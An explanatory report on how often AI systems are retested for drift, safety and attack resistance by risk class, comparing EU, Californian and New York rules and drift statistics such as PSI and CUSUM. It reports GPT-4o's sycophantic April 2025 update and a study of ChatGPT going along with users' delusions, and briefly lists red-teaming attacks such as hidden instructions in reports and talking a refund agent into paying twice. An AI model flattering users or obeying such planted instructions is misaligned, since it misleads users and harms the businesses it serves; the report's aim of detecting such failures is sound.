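# How often to test AI systems for drift, safety and resistance to attack, by risk class, and how to anchor the results for audit

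## What is being tested, and why one test is not enough

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) usually test a system before deploying it, and approve it based on the result. That result describes the system at the time of the test, but its users, its data and the known attacks keep changing. Repeat testing means running such tests again after approval, on a schedule or after particular events, and keeping the results in a form that an outsider can check. How often to repeat the tests depends largely on the system's risk class, which is based on how much harm its failure could do.

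Pre-release tests would fall short even if nothing changed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that most of these tests take place in controlled settings and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, they found wide agreement that AI systems should be monitored after release, but very little settled practice on how to do it.

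### Four example systems

Four invented systems will serve as examples.

- A document summariser, which a company's staff use on internal reports. Mistakes waste time and now and then mislead someone, but a person reads the summary before anything happens.
- A customer-support agent on a shop's website, which answers questions and can issue refunds without asking a human. It runs on a language model that the shop rents from a supplier.
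- A loan model, which takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default. A small error here repeats itself across thousands of people.
- A frontier general-purpose model, one of the most capable of its time, which its developer offers to the public and to other firms. The summariser and the support agent may well run on it, in which case a change to it reaches them too.

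The support agent's test results could go out of date in several ways over a year. In January, the shop tests the agent on 1,000 past customer requests and finds that it makes the right refund decision in 97% of them. Two colleagues also spend a day trying to trick it, and the shop then approves it. In March, the supplier replaces the model behind the same product name. The shop has changed nothing, but the agent now grants some refunds that it used to pass to a human. In June, the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, so some refunds that were correct in May are now wrong. In September, the agent gets a tool for looking up delivery addresses, so anyone who can trick it can now get customers' addresses as well as money. In November, Christmas shoppers ask about gift cards, which hardly featured in January's requests, and a wording that tricks refund bots into paying twice spreads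 on a web forum. The shop's file still shows 97%, but nobody knows what the figure would be now.

### Drift

Drift is a change, after approval, in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system's behaviour. The loan model is the clearest example of the first two.

Suppose the lender starts advertising to students and attracts applicants with short credit histories, whom the model has rarely assessed. This is data drift, and the model's performance on last year's applicants is a poor guide to its performance on these. In concept drift, the applicants look the same as before but their risk changes. For example, if unemployment rises, people with a given income and debt might default 15% of the time instead of 10%. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) also uses the example of a recession, which changes what a feature such as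 employment status implies about risk.

The mathematics is short. Write X for an applicant's features, y for the outcome (default or repayment) and t for the time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, splits the joint probability of the two into

P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y | X).

Data drift is a change in the first factor, how common each kind of applicant is. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in the second, how likely each kind is to default. The review uses "concept drift" for both. According to the review, a change in the first factor alone is also called "virtual drift", because it doesn't move the correct dividing line between good and bad loans. In practice the two changes often occur together.

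The distinction affects how soon a tester can detect drift. A lender can see data drift on the day applications come in, but concept drift shows only once borrowers have had time to default, which can take years. The NIST publication lists late or missing outcome data among the main obstacles to monitoring. Borrowers also react to the model. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a bank's data scientist describes customers who had worked out that a busy account raised their loan limit. Once customers move money around to look busy, account activity no longer relates to repayment in the same way.

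Even when the outcomes are known, it can be hard to tell what kind of drift has occurred. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on loans that the LendingClub platform made in 2013 and tested them on its loans from 2016. The default rate in the data was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models ranked applicants about as well as before. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, they rated the defaulter as riskier 62 to 66% of the time, which was modest but no worse than in 2013. But their predicted probabilities of default were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A lender that monitored only the ranking would have missed this error and priced loans on a default rate about a third too low.

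This may be concept drift, but the dataset includes only loans whose outcome was already known, which could overrepresent defaults in the later years. The mix of borrowers may also have changed. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the data are not enough to determine the cause.

Behaviour drift is a change in the system itself, so that the same input gets a different answer. The supplier is usually the cause. Providers of language models update the model, its safety rules and the infrastructure that serves it without changing the address customers use to reach it (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). For example, the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over nineteen months (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). *Silent Updates*, the paper that reports this, also distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the system around it, such as its standing instructions, filters, search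 index or tools. The shop itself made a change of the second kind in September.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's behaviour can change between tests. The study examined how ChatGPT responds to users who voice delusions or conspiracy theories. It ran 14 opening prompts from an existing benchmark as 20-turn conversations in October 2025, and compared the scores with the benchmark's own results from August. In August, ChatGPT-5, reached through its programming interface, showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, going along with the delusion) as helpful behaviour. In October, under the same model name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour. The older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure produced the result. The ChatGPT-5 model name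 ended in "latest", so OpenAI had never promised that the model behind it would stay the same. The study is small and the change was an improvement, but anyone relying on the August result in October would have been badly wrong.

A dated model name is supposed to refer to a fixed configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) raises the question of whether a model under an unchanged, dated name still has the configuration that was evaluated a month ago. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues provide some evidence in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They checked 189 rented model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate varied widely between providers. It was 2.2 a year at one, while the 19 OpenAI services they followed had no suspected changes. Their method can detect that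 a model changed, but not whether the change mattered.

### Drift tests, safety evaluations and red-teaming

A drift test establishes whether something has changed. For the support agent, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a convenient measure. Sort every response into an outcome type (answer, decline, pass to a human, authorise the refund), put the same requests to the old version and the new one, and count how often the type differs:

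D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ],

where g(x) is the outcome for request x. If 40 of the shop's 1,000 requests come out differently after March, D is 0.04. This is no verdict. The 40 changes could all be improvements, and an answer that has become false while remaining an "answer" does not count at all. Some of the 40 may also be noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions found that a single version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers simply asked again. So the shop needs to know how much its agent varies on an ordinary day before it can read anything into 4%.

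A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether a system can or does behave dangerously, scored against criteria that the testers set beforehand. It establishes whether known dangers are within limits, but it cannot find a danger that nobody wrote a criterion for. The shop might decide that the agent may wrongly pay out on at most 5 requests in 1,000, and then measure how often it does. The result doesn't show whether the agent has drifted, because an agent that was never good enough can fail without drifting, and one that has drifted a long way can still pass.

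Red-teaming looks for those by having people or programs try to make the system fail, as an attacker or a careless user might, and change tactics as they learn. The name comes from war games in which red stood for the enemy, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army of 1812. The paper argues that AI red teams put too much effort into testing the model alone and too little into the system and the people around it. That criticism applies to the support agent, where the costly failure is a payment, and whether one goes out depends as much on the refund tool and its limits as on the model's behaviour. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a week without one proves much less, because the result depends on who was trying and which techniques they knew.

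| System | Drift test | Safety evaluation | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Summarise the same reports again and compare | Count invented facts against a set limit | Hide instructions in a report and see whether the summariser follows them |
| Support agent | Compare outcomes on a fixed set of requests | Measure wrongful refunds against a set limit | Try to talk the agent into paying twice |
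| Loan model | Compare new applicants with those in the training data, and predicted with actual defaults | Check error rates for different groups of applicants against set limits | Adjust an application until a bad risk scores well |
| Frontier model | Compare refusals on a fixed set of prompts | Measure how far the model could help with a cyberattack | Look for wordings that get past the safeguards |

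### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A system can pass its tests and still go wrong, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. OpenAI updated the model, then one of the main ones behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the model had endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

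Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and launched it. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

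OpenAI believes the harm came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The live comparison also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared the bias it was meant to detect.

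Running the same tests every day would not have helped, because none of them covered the fault. OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, and it reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products. Neither covered a routine update to the model's personality. A drift test that compared how the old and new versions responded to, say, a foolish business plan would probably have caught the fault, but only if the test included prompts of that kind. A testing schedule therefore has to set dates for revising the tests as well as for running them. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before launches and to letting behaviour problems block a release.

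Any user could see the flattery, but OpenAI's own account is the public's only source for what the tests showed beforehand and how the company weighed the results.

### Testing, reporting and auditing

Cadence is the schedule for repeating a test, set by calendar, by event or both. A trigger is an event that requires a test before the next scheduled date, such as the shop adding its new address tool. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests red-teaming high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones every six months, with extra rounds after a significant change such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection.

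People often confuse cadence with two other intervals. One is how often the results reach someone who can act on them, such as a manager, a customer or a regulator. The other is how often an outsider does an audit, an independent check of whether the organisation did what it claims or is required to do. The shop could run a drift test every night, report to its risk committee every month and have an audit once a year. If it advertises only an "annual audit", customers can't tell how often it tests. If it tests nightly but reports quarterly, a failure can go unreported for three months.

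There is no consensus on the right intervals between tests. Rao and colleagues list the proper cadence and the difference between monitoring and an audit as open questions. One participant in their workshops asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. Outsiders cannot easily check for themselves either. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found none that lets an outside party confirm that the model now in use is the one in the published safety evaluation.

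An auditor who comes once a year has to judge tests that took place up to twelve months earlier, mostly from files the organisation itself kept. If the organisation can delete a failed run or backdate a test to before an incident without leaving a trace, the auditor cannot tell whether the records are accurate. The records therefore need to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change can be detected.

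## Risk classes and the testing intervals that rules attach to them

How often an organisation has to test an AI system depends on which rules cover the system, and most rules go by its risk class. Some lawmakers and companies assign the class by the system's purpose, others by the computing power used to build the model and the size of its developer, and a company can also calculate its own score. The same system can be in a low class under one method and a high class under another.

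### How a system gets its class

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses outright, and since 2 December 2026 the bans have included systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The next class is high-risk systems, which either form part of a regulated product, such as a car, a toy or a medical device, or serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, detecting exam fraud or scoring credit. A further group, which includes most chatbots, has transparency duties, meaning that people must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is minimal-risk, and the Act requires almost nothing of it.

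The loan model is the easiest of the four example systems to classify. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's guide to one part of the high-risk list, describes an almost identical system, which turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a number that a lender uses to decide on a consumer loan or mortgage.

The shop's support agent is not on the high-risk list, because a refund on a pair of shoes is not an essential service. The shop does have a transparency duty, so it must make clear to customers that they are talking to an AI. This duty applies now, because the EU's recent postponement of other parts of the Act does not extend to systems that deal directly with people, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act does not require the shop to test whether the agent pays the right refunds.

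The summariser is minimal-risk as long as staff use it on ordinary internal reports. The Commission's examples show how easily a different use can change that. A tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits falls within the high-risk list, and is exempt from the duties only because it does nothing but summarise and the official must review the relevant information. A chatbot that tells the official an applicant's age is exempt for similar reasons, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk. A company can therefore move its summariser into another class without changing the software, by letting another department use it. Borderline cases are common enough that in May the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

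A frontier model can serve almost any purpose, so its use is a poor guide to its risk. Lawmakers instead classify these models by the computing power used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

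A developer can work out which side of such a line its model falls on before testing it. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement alongside the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that contains the rules, they warned that the 10^25 line could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A revenue threshold can cover too few models, because it exempts small firms, which can also train dangerous models. The California Legislature acknowledged that dangerous models from small firms might need further legislation.

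The shop can't learn much about its support agent from any of these methods, so it has good reason to score the agent itself. Suppose a company rates each system from 1 to 3 on how much harm a failure could do, how far the system acts without a person, and how hard its actions are to undo, then multiplies the three ratings. The scores below are invented, but the Code also lists autonomy and irreversibility as factors in a model's risk.

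| System | Class under the AI Act | Over the frontier thresholds? | Harm × autonomy × irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Minimal | No | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Support agent | Transparency-only | No | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Loan model | High-risk | No | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 |
| Frontier model | General-purpose with systemic risk | Yes | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |

The support agent and the loan model both score 12, although the Act regulates the loan model heavily and the agent hardly at all. That is a reason to test the agent more than the law requires, but the scoring can also rank systems badly. A system whose mistakes could kill someone, but whose every output a doctor checks, would score 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 and rank below the support agent. A company could correct for this with a rule that a 3 for harm always puts a system in the top class. It should also consider who does the scoring, since a team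 that has to pay for the tests has a motive to score low.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test the system against them before release. For the loan model, a threshold might be that the predicted default rate is within 2 percentage points of the actual rate, with 95% confidence.

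The duties after release are much less definite. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, with "regular systematic review and updating", but the Act sets no interval for these reviews. *Article 72* adds post-market monitoring in proportion to the system's risks. The provider must follow a written plan and collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system lasts.

That plan is the most likely place to find an interval. If the lender writes that it will compare predicted with actual defaults every quarter, an auditor can check whether it did, whereas "periodically" would leave very little to check. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which may include suggested intervals.

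*Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months.

Six months is a short time to keep a loan model's logs. If a borrower stops paying after 18 months, a lender that kept to the minimum could have deleted the log of its decision a year earlier, and could no longer compare the prediction with the outcome. An auditor who comes once a year might find half of the year's logs gone. Under the same article, however, financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires, and they meet the monitoring duty by following that law's rules on internal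 governance. A bank's actual interval is therefore more likely to come from its financial supervisor than from the AI Act.

The Act comes closest to compulsory retesting in its rule on substantial modification. Under *Article 43*, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, describes a substantial modification as a change in the system's intended purpose or a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. For credit scoring, as for most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body.

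This rule can catch changes that the provider makes, but it misses the drift most likely to harm a lender. In a recession, borrowers' risk changes while the model stays the same, so the lender doesn't have to do a new assessment, even if the model's predictions are as far off as those that Shoeibi and colleagues tested on the LendingClub loans. Only the lender's own monitoring would show the error, at whatever interval the lender had chosen.

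*Article 44* limits how long an outside assessor's certificate for a high-risk system can last to four years for Annex III uses and five for regulated products, and any extension requires a reassessment. The loan model will never have such a certificate because its provider assesses it internally, and four years would be a long time to rely on one result anyway.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said this was because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late.

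Under the same regulation, a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore deploy a loan model in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it made no significant design changes. This creates an awkward incentive to avoid updates, because a model that nobody updates becomes the most outdated as its applicants change.

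### The EU Code of Practice for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable models have more specific rules. The AI Act requires them to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how, so the Code of Practice of July 2025 provides the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company might sign because regulators will presume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, while Meta announced that it would not sign.

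A company that does not sign the Code of Practice can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but it must still comply with the Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It reports in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

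Signatories test at two levels. Measure 1.2 of the Code requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated sets of questions, at trigger points throughout the model's life. The developer chooses these points and justifies them in its Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. The developer can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses when it runs, or what the model can act on. One developer might therefore commit to monthly evaluations and another to evaluations after each doubling of training compute, and both could satisfy the measure.

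A full assessment takes far more work. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them using state-of-the-art evaluations, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most of the evaluations. The developer must carry out a full assessment before release, and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 arise.

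Measure 7.6 concerns the Model Report, in which the developer explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
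- for every systemic risk, the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

The update must rest on a full assessment, so this requirement is closer to a testing interval than anything in the Act's high-risk rules. It is still looser than it looks, because the developer need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that it judges "still appropriate". To use the exception for an unchanged model, the developer also has to know that the model has not changed, which a drift test can check. Even if the model stays the same for a year, attackers can find new wordings that defeat its safeguards.

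For developments like that, the Code relies on early updates. The developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- a condition has come about that the developer had itself listed as one that would undo its case;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
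- the way people use the model, or build it into other systems, has changed or will change materially;
- a serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments cast serious doubt on the earlier evaluations, or evaluation methods have improved materially.

The Code does not cover the shop, which only rents a model, but its list would have worked well for the support agent. The supplier's new model in March and the address tool in September both changed what the agent could do. The Christmas shoppers changed how it was used, and the trick on the web forum cast doubt on January's red-teaming. A company in any risk class could copy the list into its own testing policy.

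If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated assessment and report, it must finish both before releasing the new version. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it learns of the problem. The word "materially" gives developers further discretion. For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 altered the model's tendencies through further training. But the systemic risks that every signatory must consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and a developer could have argued that flattery did not affect these risks enough to require a new assessment.

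Under Measure 1.3, the developer must assess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think that it is inadequate or that the developer is not following it. This assessment reviews the developer's procedures and can reveal that a promised test never happened, but it does not involve testing a model.

The Code sets no interval for red-teaming. Its security appendix requires "frequent red-teaming" of the defences that protect the model from theft, as appropriate to the risk. The same appendix does set an interval for access reviews, requiring the developer to check at least every six months who has access to an unreleased model's parameters. This may be because it is easy to tell whether a company has reviewed an access list, but much harder to define what one round of red-teaming should include.

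Signatories must keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years after the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later (Measure 9.4), and descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market (Measure 10.1). The records may well outlast the model, and few of the people who ran the tests are likely to be available to explain them by the end of that time.

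### California's SB 53 and its successors

SB 53 sets a three-month interval for reporting. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, such as engineers letting an unreleased model write code. Catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

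The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. Cal OES's page for filing these reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the clause but does not define "reasonable". The clause also does not set how often the developer must make an assessment, so on a literal reading, a developer that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise.

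The other recurring duty is a yearly review of the developer's published framework, which serves much the same purpose as the Framework under the EU Code. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Each developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

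SB 53 does, however, give legal force to testing intervals that developers set for themselves. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if they don't. If a developer commits in its framework to testing for dangerous capabilities every six months, skipping a test breaks the law. The developer can change the commitment, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. These rules may discourage developers from committing to an interval at all.

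*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53 as a response to two risks, that acting too early could entrench bad rules and that acting too late could leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose evidence about it, which governments can check and use for later rules. On this view, the lack of a testing interval is deliberate. The drawback is that two developers with identical models can test at very different rates and both comply.

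California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois adds a yearly audit. These deadlines and audits make failures harder to hide, but they do not set how often anyone must test for them.

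### Fixed intervals in particular sectors

Rules for particular sectors more often specify a testing interval. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

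This is a real testing interval, since someone has to recalculate the results every year. But it covers only one kind of fault, and it depends only on the calendar. The audit stays valid for the rest of the year even if the supplier replaces the model the day after the audit.

For the loan model, the nearest US equivalent is the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued to banks in 2011. It told banks to review each model at least once a year to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient. The review could lead to new tests but did not have to include any. Regulators have since given banks more freedom to set the frequency of these reviews.

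US rules for medical devices tie testing to changes in the device instead of to dates. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make to an AI device and the tests each change must pass. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes is similar, but for a system like the loan model, no outside body approves the plan.

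### The rules compared

Six of the eleven entries in the table below give a number of months or years. Five of those numbers apply to a report, a review or the renewal of a certificate. Of these five, the six-month Model Report comes closest to testing because it is based on a full assessment, but the developer may reuse earlier results. Only New York City's bias audit sets a fixed interval for testing the system itself, and it covers none of the four example systems. The other rules that require tests after release either tie them to a change or let the company decide when to run them.

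| Class | Rule | What must recur | Interval | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and transparency-only (EU) | AI Act | No test | None | None |
| High-risk (EU) | AI Act, Article 9 | Review of risk management | "Regular" | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| High-risk (EU) | AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring of performance | Left to the provider's plan | Binding once the high-risk duties apply |
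| High-risk (EU) | AI Act, Article 43 | Conformity assessment | After each substantial modification | Binding once the high-risk duties apply |
| High-risk with an outside certificate (EU) | AI Act, Article 44 | Reassessment to renew the certificate | At most 4 years (Annex III) or 5 years (products) | Binding once the high-risk duties apply |
| General-purpose with systemic risk (EU) | Code of Practice, Measure 1.2 | Lighter evaluations | At trigger points the developer chooses | Voluntary |
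| General-purpose with systemic risk (EU) | Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 | Updated Model Report, based on a full assessment | 6 months, with three exceptions; sooner if the case for acceptable risk weakens | Voluntary |
| General-purpose with systemic risk (EU) | Code of Practice, Measure 1.3 | Assessment of the Framework | 12 months, or sooner with reason | Voluntary |
| Large frontier developer (California) | SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Binding |
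| Large frontier developer (California) | SB 53 | Review of the framework | 1 year | Binding |
| Automated hiring tools (New York City) | Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit | 1 year | Binding |

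## How drift is detected

The lender can check the loan model for drift by comparing new applicants with those in the training data, and predicted defaults with actual ones. Comparing defaults gives better evidence, but banks use the applicant comparison as an early warning while they wait for default data.

### Comparing applicants

The most common measure for the first comparison is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bins, for example by income or by predicted risk, and notes what share of applicants fell into each bin when it built the model. Later it does the same for current applicants and calculates

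PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e),

where e is a bin's baseline share, a is its current share, and the sum runs over all bins. A bin whose share has not changed adds zero. Any other bin adds a positive amount, because a − e and ln(a / e) always have the same sign, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out.

Suppose that 50% of the baseline applicants were low-risk, 30% medium and 20% high. After the lender advertises to students, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%. The low-risk bin adds (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022, the medium bin adds nothing and the high-risk bin adds (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041. The index is therefore 0.063. If the shares then change to 30%, 30% and 40%, the index rises to 0.102 + 0 + 0.139 = 0.241.

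By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything above 0.25 a substantial one. By these limits, the first shift is no substantial change and the second is a small one, although the share of high-risk applicants has doubled. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes the limits to Lewis, who wrote an early book on credit scoring. They are a weak rule of thumb. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that lenders use them without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed changes.

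The limits also ignore the number of applicants. For small changes, the index is close to Σ (a − e)² / e, which is the standard chi-squared statistic divided by the number of current applicants, so we can calculate how much it varies by chance. With ten equal bins and 100 applicants, it exceeds 0.1 more than a third of the time even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 applicants, it exceeds 0.0017 by chance only one time in twenty, so a lender that waits for 0.1 ignores real shifts many times larger than chance variation. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two periods, which can easily happen with many bins and few applicants.

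The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative shares. To test for a change in income, the lender calculates the share of earlier applicants and the share of current applicants who earned each income level or less, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. In the first shift above, the cumulative shares go from 50%, 80% and 100% to 40%, 70% and 100%, so the largest gap is 0.10. The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if the income distribution had not changed.

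This takes account of the number of applicants, but when that number is large, it detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender with 100,000 applicants in each period, whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, so the change is statistically significant by any usual standard, but hardly any lender would care about it. They suggest instead measuring the size of the change in a way that doesn't depend on the number of applicants. The test also needs values that have an order, such as income, so it is of little use for data such as whether someone applied online, by phone or in a branch.

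None of these measures shows why the applicants look different. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone for its advertising, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The lender using the model should also check each attribute separately, because the average prediction can stay the same even when the applicants change a lot, if one attribute moves predicted risk up and another moves it down.

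### Waiting for defaults

The stability index cannot detect concept drift, so the lender has to wait for outcomes to detect it. A common definition of default is three missed payments within 12 months. A lender that uses it cannot fully check January's predictions until the following January. It can look at early missed payments in the meantime, but then it has to assume they still predict default as they used to.

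Once outcomes do arrive, a small rise is hard to tell from bad luck in any single month. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence across months. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, for inspecting things like factory output. The rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k),

where x_t is this month's excess over the expected number of defaults and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The lender raises an alarm when S passes a limit that it set beforehand. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good months does not build up credit that would hide a later problem.

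Suppose 100 loans reach the end of their first year each month, and the model predicts 10 defaults among them. The lender sets k at 2 and the limit at 6.

| Month | Defaults | Excess over 10 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | 3 | 7 |

No single month's count would cause concern. If the true default rate is still 10%, 13 or more defaults occur about one month in five, and 15 or more about one month in fourteen. But the sum passes the limit in month 5. With these settings, a false alarm would occur about once every six years if the rate stayed at 10%.

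### The cost of looking every day

A false alarm every six years sounds acceptable, but many monitoring systems do far worse, because they run an ordinary statistical test again and again. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the lender runs one every day on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79.

The figure is lower if each day's test reuses most of the previous day's data, but the problem remains. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated data that never changed and tested it at the 10% level. With a single check, the false-alarm rate was about 10%. With a new check after every observation, the rate soon rose well above that.

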